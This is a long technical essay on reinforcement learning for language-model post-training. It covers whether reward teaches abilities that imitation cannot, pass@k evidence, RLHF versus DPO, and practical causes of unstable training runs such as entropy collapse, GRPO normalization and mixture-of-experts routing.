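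It isn't clear what should count as reinforcement learning. Xiaomi describes on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning in which the teacher model supplies the reward, and by default it also adds ordinary rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek describes on-policy distillation as a replacement for reinforcement learning. By DeepSeek's definition, the last step in making V4 was imitation, and rewards affected the final model only through its teachers.

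All of this comes from companies that release their models' weights. The leading closed laboratories say that they use reinforcement learning but do not publish full recipes, and Lambert can say only that models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If that is right, OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning more heavily than most recipes published in those months suggest, but it has not released the figures needed to check this.

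## Whether reward teaches anything that imitation cannot

When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, it described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to reach with prompts. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explained that the training used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining, so it had limited power to teach anything new. By 2026 some companies were devoting a much larger share to training with reward, in the hope of producing new abilities. Sceptics accept that reward makes a model better at using what it has learned, but doubt that it teaches the model anything more.

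### What good examples leave open

Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher, was puzzled by the enthusiasm for RLHF that followed ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning is much harder than imitation, and he wondered why people didn't just collect more good answers for models to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) gave little weight to the common argument that imitation penalizes a model for wording a good answer differently from the example, since supervised fine-tuning works well in practice. He found an argument from learning theory more convincing.

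Many rules can fit the same good examples. Suppose a teacher has powers of two in mind and shows a learner 2, 4, 8 and 16. The learner concludes that the rule is even numbers. More powers of two will never correct this, because they are all even. But if the learner can propose numbers and tries 6, a single "no" rules out even numbers. A careless teacher can therefore mislead the learner permanently by giving only examples, but not if the teacher has to answer the learner's proposals truthfully.

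In the same way, a language model trained on expert answers might learn that good answers sound confident. More expert answers will never include one that is confident but wrong, whereas the model's own answers will include some, and those can receive a low reward.

The argument depends on the corrections being truthful, but a reward model's scores are often wrong. It also supports using any algorithm that trains the model on judgments of its own answers, not just policy gradients. Goldberg avoids this second difficulty by counting any method that uses an external score as reinforcement learning.

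### Facts the model does not know

Goldberg's main argument, which comes from a talk by John Schulman, concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory. Suppose a training example asks who was mayor of a small town in 1950 and gives the right name. If the model came across that name in pretraining, the example teaches it to recall what it knows. If it didn't, the example raises the probability of a name the model has no basis for giving. The model may just memorize that one fact, but it may also learn to produce a plausible name whenever someone asks for one.

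The person who writes the example can't tell which of these is happening, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. Adding examples that end in "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem, since nobody can say which questions should get that answer.

Reward doesn't require such a list. Invented names are usually wrong and earn low scores, so over time the model should learn to rely on its memory or decline to answer. However, this depends on how the scores are set. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains $p - (1-p)c$ on average by answering, so it should answer only if

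$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The usual verifiable reward sets $c$ to 0, so wrong guesses are not penalized and reinforcement learning, too, can teach a model to make things up. Goldberg suggested penalties of this kind but thought they would be hard to get right. The Decoder's report on Schulman's talk also listed reward model design among the practical problems.

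The argument implies that a model trained on the answers of another company's model will learn to give answers it has no basis for, because the two models know different facts. K2-V2, which imitated an OpenAI model, fits this prediction, since it hallucinated much less after reinforcement learning. But K2-V2 is only one model, and it was rewarded for solving problems, not for admitting ignorance.

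One reader of Goldberg's note objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's parameters, so the model might learn the new fact. Later experiments mostly support Schulman. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that a model learned unfamiliar facts slowly and, as it learned them, made more mistakes about facts it had known before. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues found that training a model on more accurate answers did not necessarily make its own answers more accurate. But they also found that the reinforcement learning stage could lead a model to invent facts, so reward does not reliably prevent the problem.

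### InstructGPT's own figures

Another reader pointed out that OpenAI's published results seemed to contradict Schulman, who had co-written the paper. According to OpenAI, labelers found made-up information in 41.4% of answers from GPT-3, 7.8% from the supervised model and 17.2% from InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning therefore appears to have more than doubled the supervised model's rate. Ouyang and colleagues give a higher figure for InstructGPT in the paper, 21%.

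These figures combine three model sizes, and the paper breaks them down only in a chart. One commenter read the chart as showing that the supervised model invented less only at 175 billion parameters. That reading helps Schulman's case less than it seems to, because it would make the problem worst in the largest and most important model. If the supervised model had no lead at the smaller sizes, its lead at the largest must be at least the combined gap of 9.4 points, assuming that labelers rated the same mix of sizes for both methods.

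A better defence is that the labelers were checking for something else. They counted information that was missing from a text supplied in the prompt, such as an article to summarize. Goldberg thinks imitation works well for such tasks and limits his argument to answers from memory. The TruthfulQA benchmark is closer to what he had in mind, because its 817 questions come with no text to consult. These are the percentages of answers that were both true and informative:

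| Parameters | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 18.6 | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Here the models trained by reward did better at every size, but the result depends on the prompt. When the researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the largest supervised model's answers were true 85% of the time, compared with 61% for InstructGPT. It did this mostly by declining, since only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. But because it declined so readily when told to, it had not simply learned to bluff.

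TruthfulQA also mainly tests popular misconceptions, not obscure facts like the mayor's name. Schulman's premise holds up well, but Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use reinforcement learning to get truthful answers is too strong.

### Why a detour through a reward model can help

RLHF usually outperforms DPO, although both can learn from the same human comparisons. In theory, RLHF should have no advantage, because its reward model contains no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. Answers that the policy samples add none either, because the reward model labels them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the difference in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

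They first proved that under ideal conditions the two routes end in the same place. The idea is easiest to see without a starting model. Let the reward for an answer be the logarithm of the probability that some policy gives it. Fitting this reward to the comparisons picks out a policy $\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward plus entropy, which is

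$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

This is highest when $\pi = \hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning only recovers the policy that direct training already found. The proof assumes that optimization is perfect and that reward models and policies can express the same set of preferences.

Real training did not behave this way. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO for both routes so that any difference couldn't come from the optimizer. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online model's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline model's. A round of online training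 also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

Nearly tripling the prompts for online training barely helped, so the number of samples does not explain why online training helped. It still helped when all the original comparisons came from a single model's answers.

Their explanation is that checking is often simpler than producing. You can check a route through a maze by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze you need to know which way to turn at every junction. A limited number of comparisons may be enough to learn how to check a route but not how to walk the maze. Starting with a reward model narrows the search to policies that are best for some fairly simple reward, while offline DPO has to search among all policies.

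If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, where online training gained about one point at most. They then replaced the judge with a version of ROUGE, and online training gained nothing. A checker for that metric would have to memorize the human references, and anyone who had them could write a perfect summary by copying.

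This is more convincing than an explanation fitted afterwards because its predictions could have failed. But both results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve, and a reward model without access to the references will give poor guidance whether or not the theory is right. All the experiments also used the same summarization data.

The explanation would account for much of the advantage of online over offline training in the previous comparisons. Under this explanation, reward adds no new knowledge, because the policy only makes better use of judgements people have already given. Verifiable rewards differ because when a program tests a new piece of code, the result is information that was in no dataset. Training with verifiable rewards is therefore more likely to produce new abilities.

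### New rules and old skills

A model that has learned a simple rule should cope better when the details of a task change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use left and right. After some initial supervised training, the researchers continued with either more supervised training or PPO. These are the percentages correct under the new rules, for the versions without images:

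| Task | Starting model | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The contrast is large, but most of it comes from how badly the supervised models did. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model kept giving compass directions, as all its examples had. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that varying the instructions in the supervised data removed much of this weakness in the same card game. With worked reasoning added to the examples, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues showed that imitating narrow examples is risky, a weaker claim than the one in their title. They also needed the initial supervised stage, because reinforcement learning failed without it.

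Reward may have a clearer advantage over imitation in preserving the abilities a model already has. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well and found that those trained by reinforcement learning had lost less of their other abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models.

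There are usually many ways to do a new task. Reinforcement learning strengthens the ones the model already tries, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model's behavior. Supervised training pulls the model toward the solutions in its examples. For the small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues built supervised examples that were correct and as close as possible to what the original model would produce. Training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

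*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. On-policy data protected old skills, rather than the KL penalty. The data didn't have to come from the very latest version of the model, since supervised training on answers that the model wrote at the start of each pass through the data also reduced forgetting.

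InstructGPT is a counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation. At 175 billion parameters, its score on reading comprehension (SQuAD, without worked examples) fell from 64.3 to 57.7 after supervised fine-tuning and then to 43.7 after PPO. Its score on translation from French fell from 38.9 to 36.9 and then to 24.2. *RL's Razor* can still explain these results if PPO moved the model further than supervised fine-tuning did, because it predicts forgetting from how far the model moves, whichever algorithm is used. The claim therefore describes a tendency, and a long run against a reward model may be an exception.

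### Allowing many attempts

Better transfer and less forgetting do not show that reward adds ability. The best-known evidence that it doesn't is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. An ordinary test score is pass@1, while pass@k with a large $k$ also counts problems that the model solves only occasionally.

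Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and after reinforcement learning it solves one of them in 90% of its attempts and the other never. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models trained by reward were ahead on the first attempt, but their starting models caught up and passed them within tens or hundreds of attempts. In a controlled test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

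| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Making the trained model's output as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. A model that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. In these experiments, only imitation added ability, and it depended on having a stronger model to imitate.

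Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples, as Choshen and colleagues said of translation in 2019. Training ran for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers to each, so the model attempted each training problem about 230 times. It was therefore unlikely to find a solution that the base model would miss in 256 attempts.

The narrowing is less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and the models trained with three of them scored slightly higher than the base model on new problems at 256 attempts. The large losses came with longer training. To support their claim that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model, they also compared the probabilities the base model assigned to each kind of solution, but for only two problems.

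Lucky guesses are a more serious concern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including a given answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six it had solved (leaving out an unclear case), and the trained model for four of six. So most of the successes were real. But one of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct reaches its answer because two mistakes cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

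### The replies

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) addressed this weakness. Its researchers had another model check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reward outperformed its base model on recent AIME problems, even at 1,024 attempts. This weakens the earlier finding for AIME, but lucky answers can't explain the programming results, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

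Another reply is that Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. For *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest, and smallest in mathematics it could already do well.

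*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) connects the dispute to Goldberg's argument. Training only on correct answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large $k$. Training only to make wrong answers less likely improved pass@k over the base model at every $k$ up to 256. The narrowing may come largely from training on correct answers. A correction leaves all the untried answers open, as the argument about negative feedback would lead us to expect.

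### Evidence from 2026

Some of the best evidence that reward only brings out existing ability comes from methods that train the model very little or not at all. *Reasoning with Sampling*, a 2026 conference paper, changes only how a base model picks its answers, favoring those that the model considers likely as a whole. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the score on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO. On a programming test, it did better than GRPO. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, also from 2026, closed up to 91% of the gap between base models and reasoning models by adjusting the base model's internal activity at about 12% of the tokens.

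*Spurious Rewards* used a control similar to Choshen and colleagues' constant reward. Random rewards improved a Qwen model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards can't have taught the model any mathematics, so training must have brought out habits it already had. But random rewards did little for Llama models, and many of the experiments in this debate used Qwen.

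The best evidence that reward can teach something imitation cannot comes from carefully built tasks. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* taught a model a set of invented text operations and then rewarded it for combining two of them. The model became able to combine more than two. Supervised training on its own correct answers to the same problems did not produce this ability. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2026) used programming puzzles that a base model failed even with many attempts. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test passed and then required a full solution. After a long period of almost no reward, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

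Results with ordinary problems are harder to interpret. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. The new reasoning therefore came from the teacher, as it did in Yue and colleagues' imitation experiment. On *MATH-Beyond* (2026), a set of mathematics problems chosen because small open models fail them even with 1,024 attempts, reward-trained models such as Nvidia's did poorly.

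*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the question unresolved but describes a rough consensus that reward mainly makes a base model more reliable at tasks it can already do, and may produce new behavior on tasks near the limit of its ability. That fits most of these results. Short training runs on familiar mathematics seem to bring out abilities the base model already had. Training on the invented tasks seems to teach new skills, unless a combination of old skills never counts as a new one.

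### What would settle it

Part of the dispute is over what it means for a solution to be "already there" in the base model. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a literal sense it contains every solution. A player who moves at random will also beat a Go champion eventually, but nobody would say that player knows how to play Go. The number of attempts therefore has to be limited realistically, and one fair limit is the number used in the whole training run. If the base model can solve a problem within that many attempts, reinforcement learning may only have found the solution by search and made the model remember it. Yue and colleagues' run used about 460,000 answers, far more than the 256 attempts they allowed on each problem.

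A decisive experiment would use test problems written after the base model's pretraining, so that the model couldn't have memorized them. A proof checker or thorough tests would check the answers, so that guesses wouldn't count, and no stronger model would supply solutions or hints. One copy of the base model would train by reward on easier problems, a second would imitate its own correct answers to those same problems, and a third would train on random rewards. The untrained model would get as many attempts at each test problem as the reward-trained copy had used in its entire training run.

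If the reward-trained copy regularly solved, in a few attempts, test problems that the untrained model never solved, and the other two copies did not, reward would have added an ability that imitation could not. If the untrained model solved nearly all the test problems, and this remained true as training runs grew longer and more varied, the sceptics would be right that reward only brings out abilities the model already has.

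## What became of the instability

In 2018 Irpan told most people who asked that reinforcement learning could not solve their problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reported a single training run of 100,000 GPU-hours and forecast the scores in its second half from those in the first. Researchers may have cured the instability, pretrained language models may have let them avoid it, or companies may have learned to cover the expense it causes. The answer differs for noisy learning, sensitivity to settings and random seeds, collapse, and over-optimization.

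### An easier starting point

PPO has two protections against noisy updates, the clip and the value function. Its designers tested it on small networks that began with random behavior. Ahmadian and colleagues suspected that a pretrained model didn't need such protection, and measured how probability was distributed across the 32,000 possible tokens in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned on dialogue. After the first token of an answer, about 60% of the probability went to the most likely token and more than 90% to the top 16. With so few likely tokens at each step, updates are unlikely to vary wildly.

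They then tested which parts of PPO were needed. The reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ in generalized advantage estimation from 1 to 0, so errors in the value function's predictions did more harm than the noise that a lower $\lambda$ reduces. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time. Removing it did no harm, and neither did also removing the probability ratio.

What remains is close to REINFORCE. The version they recommend samples $k$ answers to each prompt and gives each one a baseline made from the rewards of the others:

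$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 5. Each answer's weight is its reward minus a baseline, the average reward of the other three. The answer that earned 5 gets +3.33 because the others average 1.67. The answer that earned 1 gets −2, and the two that earned 2 get −0.67 each. The average update stays correct because an answer's own reward never enters its baseline. Apart from a constant factor, these weights are GRPO's advantages without the division by the standard deviation.

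GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original ones in the data. These are the percentages of comparisons that each model won:

| Training | Dialogue, Llama | Dialogue, Pythia | Summaries, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out, 4 answers | 64.1 | 43.7 | 77.9 |
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out, 2 answers | 62.2 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Rejection sampling, best of 4 | 63.3 | 42.1 | 73.2 |
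| DPO | 61.9 | 39.0 | 66.6 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 55.3 | 37.9 | 70.7 |
| PPO without clip or ratio, $\lambda = 1$ | 52.3 | 36.4 | 70.4 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 29.2 | 67.6 |

Ahmadian and colleagues reported that simplifying PPO brought gains of 3.2 to 20.3 points, though the smallest gap in their table is 2.8. Leave-one-out training with two answers also did slightly better on average than rejection sampling with four, because it learns from every answer instead of only the best.

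The largest gap probably reflects one bad PPO model more than PPO itself. In the dialogue experiment with Llama, the PPO model's answers averaged 17 tokens, compared with 61 for leave-one-out training and 104 for DPO. The runs were also short, at 600 steps or fewer for the Pythia models, and took only two gradient steps on each batch. The policy never moved far from the version that had generated the answers, so clipping had little effect.

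Still, this is good evidence that the starting model removed much of the old difficulty. But relying on the starting model also had a drawback. Choshen and colleagues had argued from the same concentration of probability that reward mostly helps models that are already nearly correct.

### Getting PPO to work twice

Other researchers kept PPO and worked on its details. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the key to stable training was limiting how far the policy moves. It also advised watching the KL divergence and the length and perplexity of answers, because the reward curve could look good while the model got worse. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts and listed more than 20 details that mattered. With those details in place, open models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters beat the 1.3-billion-parameter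 model that OpenAI had released.

Many of these details are mundane. Developers cap the length of answers to save computing, so some answers get cut off. Reward models are trained on few unfinished answers and may give them almost any score. Lambert describes the usual fix, which is to score only answers that end properly and give the rest a fixed penalty. The starting point of the value function can also matter a great deal. OpenAI started it as a copy of the reward model, while others start with the fine-tuned model and attach an untrained final layer.

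Henderson and colleagues found in 2017 that different implementations of the same algorithm could give very different results. Lambert notes that the popular open tools for RLHF still differ widely in their implementation choices. Engineering made PPO reproducible for people who copy a working setup exactly, but PPO is still sensitive to changes in that setup.

### Why entropy falls

Training reasoning models required runs of thousands of steps, and several failures appeared that short RLHF runs had mostly avoided. A common one is a steady loss of entropy, in which the model's attempts at a problem become more and more alike until there is little difference between them to compare.

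PPO's symmetric clip contributes to this. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no further benefit for raising a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Rare but useful tokens therefore become more likely only slowly. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. A token that gained the maximum every time would then need 16 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22. With this and several other changes, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 30 for ordinary GRPO.

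The higher limit isn't always enough. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Entropy exploded in the next two versions, and raising the clip's upper limit did not fix the fourth. The fifth used Clip-Cov, which withholds the update from a small share of the tokens that would lower entropy most.

Entropy can also fall for a reason unrelated to clipping. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed that random updates that average zero lower the expected entropy if entropy is a concave function of the parameters over the range of the update. This result applies to the constant reward in Choshen and colleagues' experiment. More surprisingly, it also applies to a reward of −1 for every answer, which one might expect to spread the probability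 out.

The earlier example with three answers, at probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, shows how this can happen. Suppose every answer gets a reward of −1, with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline. The model samples the most likely answer seven times in ten, and the update makes that answer less likely, which raises the entropy from 0.80 to 0.93. When the model samples one of the other two, the entropy drops to 0.46 or 0.52. The drops are less frequent than the rises but larger, so the average entropy after one update is 0.79, slightly lower than before.

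If noise alone lowers entropy, a longer training run will lower it further even when the reward is perfect. Huang and colleagues propose a KL penalty that applies only to how the model divides its probability among correct answers. The penalty still lets the model become correct more often, but discourages it from concentrating on a single correct answer.

### Groups with no signal, or the wrong one

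As a model improves, GRPO learns nothing from a growing share of its groups because every answer in them is correct. The effective batch shrinks, so updates become noisier late in training. Tracking the share of groups whose answers all get the same reward reveals the problem. DAPO drops these groups and samples more until the batch is full. According to Lambert, many developers also select problems before training that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

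A small extra term in the reward can turn a group with no signal into a group with a bad one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, used GRPO to make a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer more briefly. Correct answers earned up to 0.3 extra for being short. In three runs, the length of a wrong answer also affected its reward, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Two more runs had no such term and differed only in their random seed. The model began at 88.8% on MATH500:

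| Step | No term, first seed | No term, second seed | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| 800 | 87.0 | 67.8 | 65.4 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 1,200 | 84.4 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 61.8 | 66.2 |

All five runs still looked healthy at step 400, but answer length was already a warning sign. Answers averaged 4,678 tokens in the run that remained stable and had fallen to 2,778 in the run with the other seed.

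Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's normalization. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of their length. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which is then proportional to the weight on the length term, so the weight cancels out. A weight of 0.01 then has as much effect as a weight of 0.10, and a difference of a few tokens can count as much as the difference between right and wrong.

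This explains why a tiny weight can matter, but the rest of the case is weaker. As printed, the formula for the three runs penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, while the explanation depends on the opposite. Four of the five runs collapsed, and even if the term made no difference, the survivor would be one of the two runs without it 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues do report a similar pattern across 11 reward designs. Their remedy rewards brevity only in correct answers, adjusts the target length as the model changes, and weakens the reward for brevity when accuracy drops. It cut token use on MATH500 by 62% while keeping accuracy close to the starting model's.

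In the collapsed runs, training lowered the reward it was meant to increase, so they were not over-optimized. Apart from a small reward for format, a correct answer earned at most 1.3, so the run that ended at 59.6% accuracy could average no more than 0.77 per test problem. The surviving run averaged at least 0.84.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order calculations differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The answers therefore come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained.

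The differences are tiny, but reasoning models write long answers. If the training program's probabilities were 0.1% higher at every one of 10,000 tokens, the probability of the whole answer would be off by a factor of about 22,000. Random errors of 0.1% per token would mostly cancel, leaving the probability of the whole answer off by around 10%.

A widely used remedy reweights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap $C$:

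$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta^{\text{sample}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; C\right).$$

Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the training program gives it 0.05. The full correction would multiply the token's gradient by 5, but the Allen Institute's software caps the multiplier at $C = 2$. The cap reduces noise but makes the average slightly wrong.

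The mismatch also undermines the baseline. Subtracting a constant from the rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged only if the answers come from the policy itself. Write $g$ for the gradient of a token's log-probability in the training program, and average over tokens from the sampling program:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,g] = \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \text{Cov}(A, g).$$

The covariance is the learning signal, since it links better answers to the tokens that produced them. When the two programs agree, $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is zero, so the other term vanishes. When they disagree, that term pushes the model in the same direction whichever token it sampled. A method called score centering removes this push by subtracting $\mathbb{E}[g]$ from $g$. Lambert reports that many leading laboratories quietly use it.

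Khatri and colleagues tried a simpler repair, using 32-bit numbers in the final layer of both programs. With it, they expected training to level off at a score of 0.61 instead of 0.52. This suggests that a mismatch can hurt training without causing a crash. A team without the repair would have seen a smooth curve flatten early and might have blamed the model or the data.

Some mismatch is worth accepting for faster training. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, the processors that write answers receive new parameters mid-answer, so part of an answer may come from an older model. Training worked best when the learner could run up to eight steps ahead of these processors. The model reached about the same final score as with a more conventional schedule, but it got there sooner because fewer processors sat idle.

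### When a token changes experts

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation but makes the model's probabilities less stable. A rounding difference or a small update can switch a token to a different expert, which may change the token's probability a lot.

Methods that compare old and new probabilities token by token count such jumps as large changes in the policy. Clipping then discards some tokens and keeps others for reasons unrelated to the reward. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that a single update changed about a tenth of the experts one of its models used for the same answer. For a while the team recorded the old routes and forced the model to reuse them.

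GSPO, the Qwen team's later solution, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}.$$

This is the geometric average of the token ratios, so jumps in opposite directions cancel. Lambert lists clipping limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004, which are looser than they look because they apply to the average per token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, they allow the total probability to rise by about 50% or fall by about 26%.

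In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, GSPO led to a much higher final score than DAPO's clip, even though the model was not a mixture of experts. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, did about as well as GSPO. It caps the ratio but keeps every token's gradient, whereas PPO's clip removes the gradient of tokens whose probability has moved too far.

Most faults in large runs may be of this practical kind. In *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures they saw on Huawei's processors into four groups. Three involve disagreements between pieces of software: inconsistent copies of the model, numerical errors and inconsistent routing. Henderson and colleagues would have recognized only the fourth, which covers poor settings and badly configured rewards.

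Such faults may appear only after long training, so finding the cause can require repeating much of the run. Wang and colleagues reproduce the faults, with the same symptoms, in smaller copies of the model that have most of the experts removed. These copies need 50% to 87.5% fewer processors.

### Collapse after a good start

Some runs fail after a long period of improvement. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes: GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with either of two penalties for moving away from the starting model. With every recipe, accuracy on the 2026 AIME eventually dropped sharply.

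Their explanation starts from strategies, groups of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together. In practice, these match what people would call methods, such as solving a geometry problem with coordinates or with similar triangles. Strategies compete for probability, so one gradually takes over. This helps at first, because the dominant strategy is usually a good method. But a varied set of problems needs several methods, and accuracy breaks down when the model can reach too few of them.

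They propose a warning signal that requires little extra computing. Let $v_i$ be the direction in which answer $i$ pulls the model's raw token scores, and let $G$ be the number of answers to the problem:

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i \big\rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} \lVert v_i \rVert^2}.$$

The index is 1 if the answers pull in unrelated directions and $G$ if they all pull the same way. It stayed close to 1 for models that had not yet been trained by reward, so the researchers set the alarm at 1.013. In the GRPO run they show, the index crossed that threshold early in training, long before accuracy fell. A developer can therefore use it to see that a run is at risk, but not to decide when to stop the run.

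A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent one strategy from taking over. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by enough relative to the penalty's strength, the optimal policy still puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. The paper's remedy is to have another model suggest several strategies for each training problem, have the policy try each of them, and add a term that keeps their progress balanced. This raised scores over the comparison methods by up to 13.4 points with Qwen and 11.5 with Phi.

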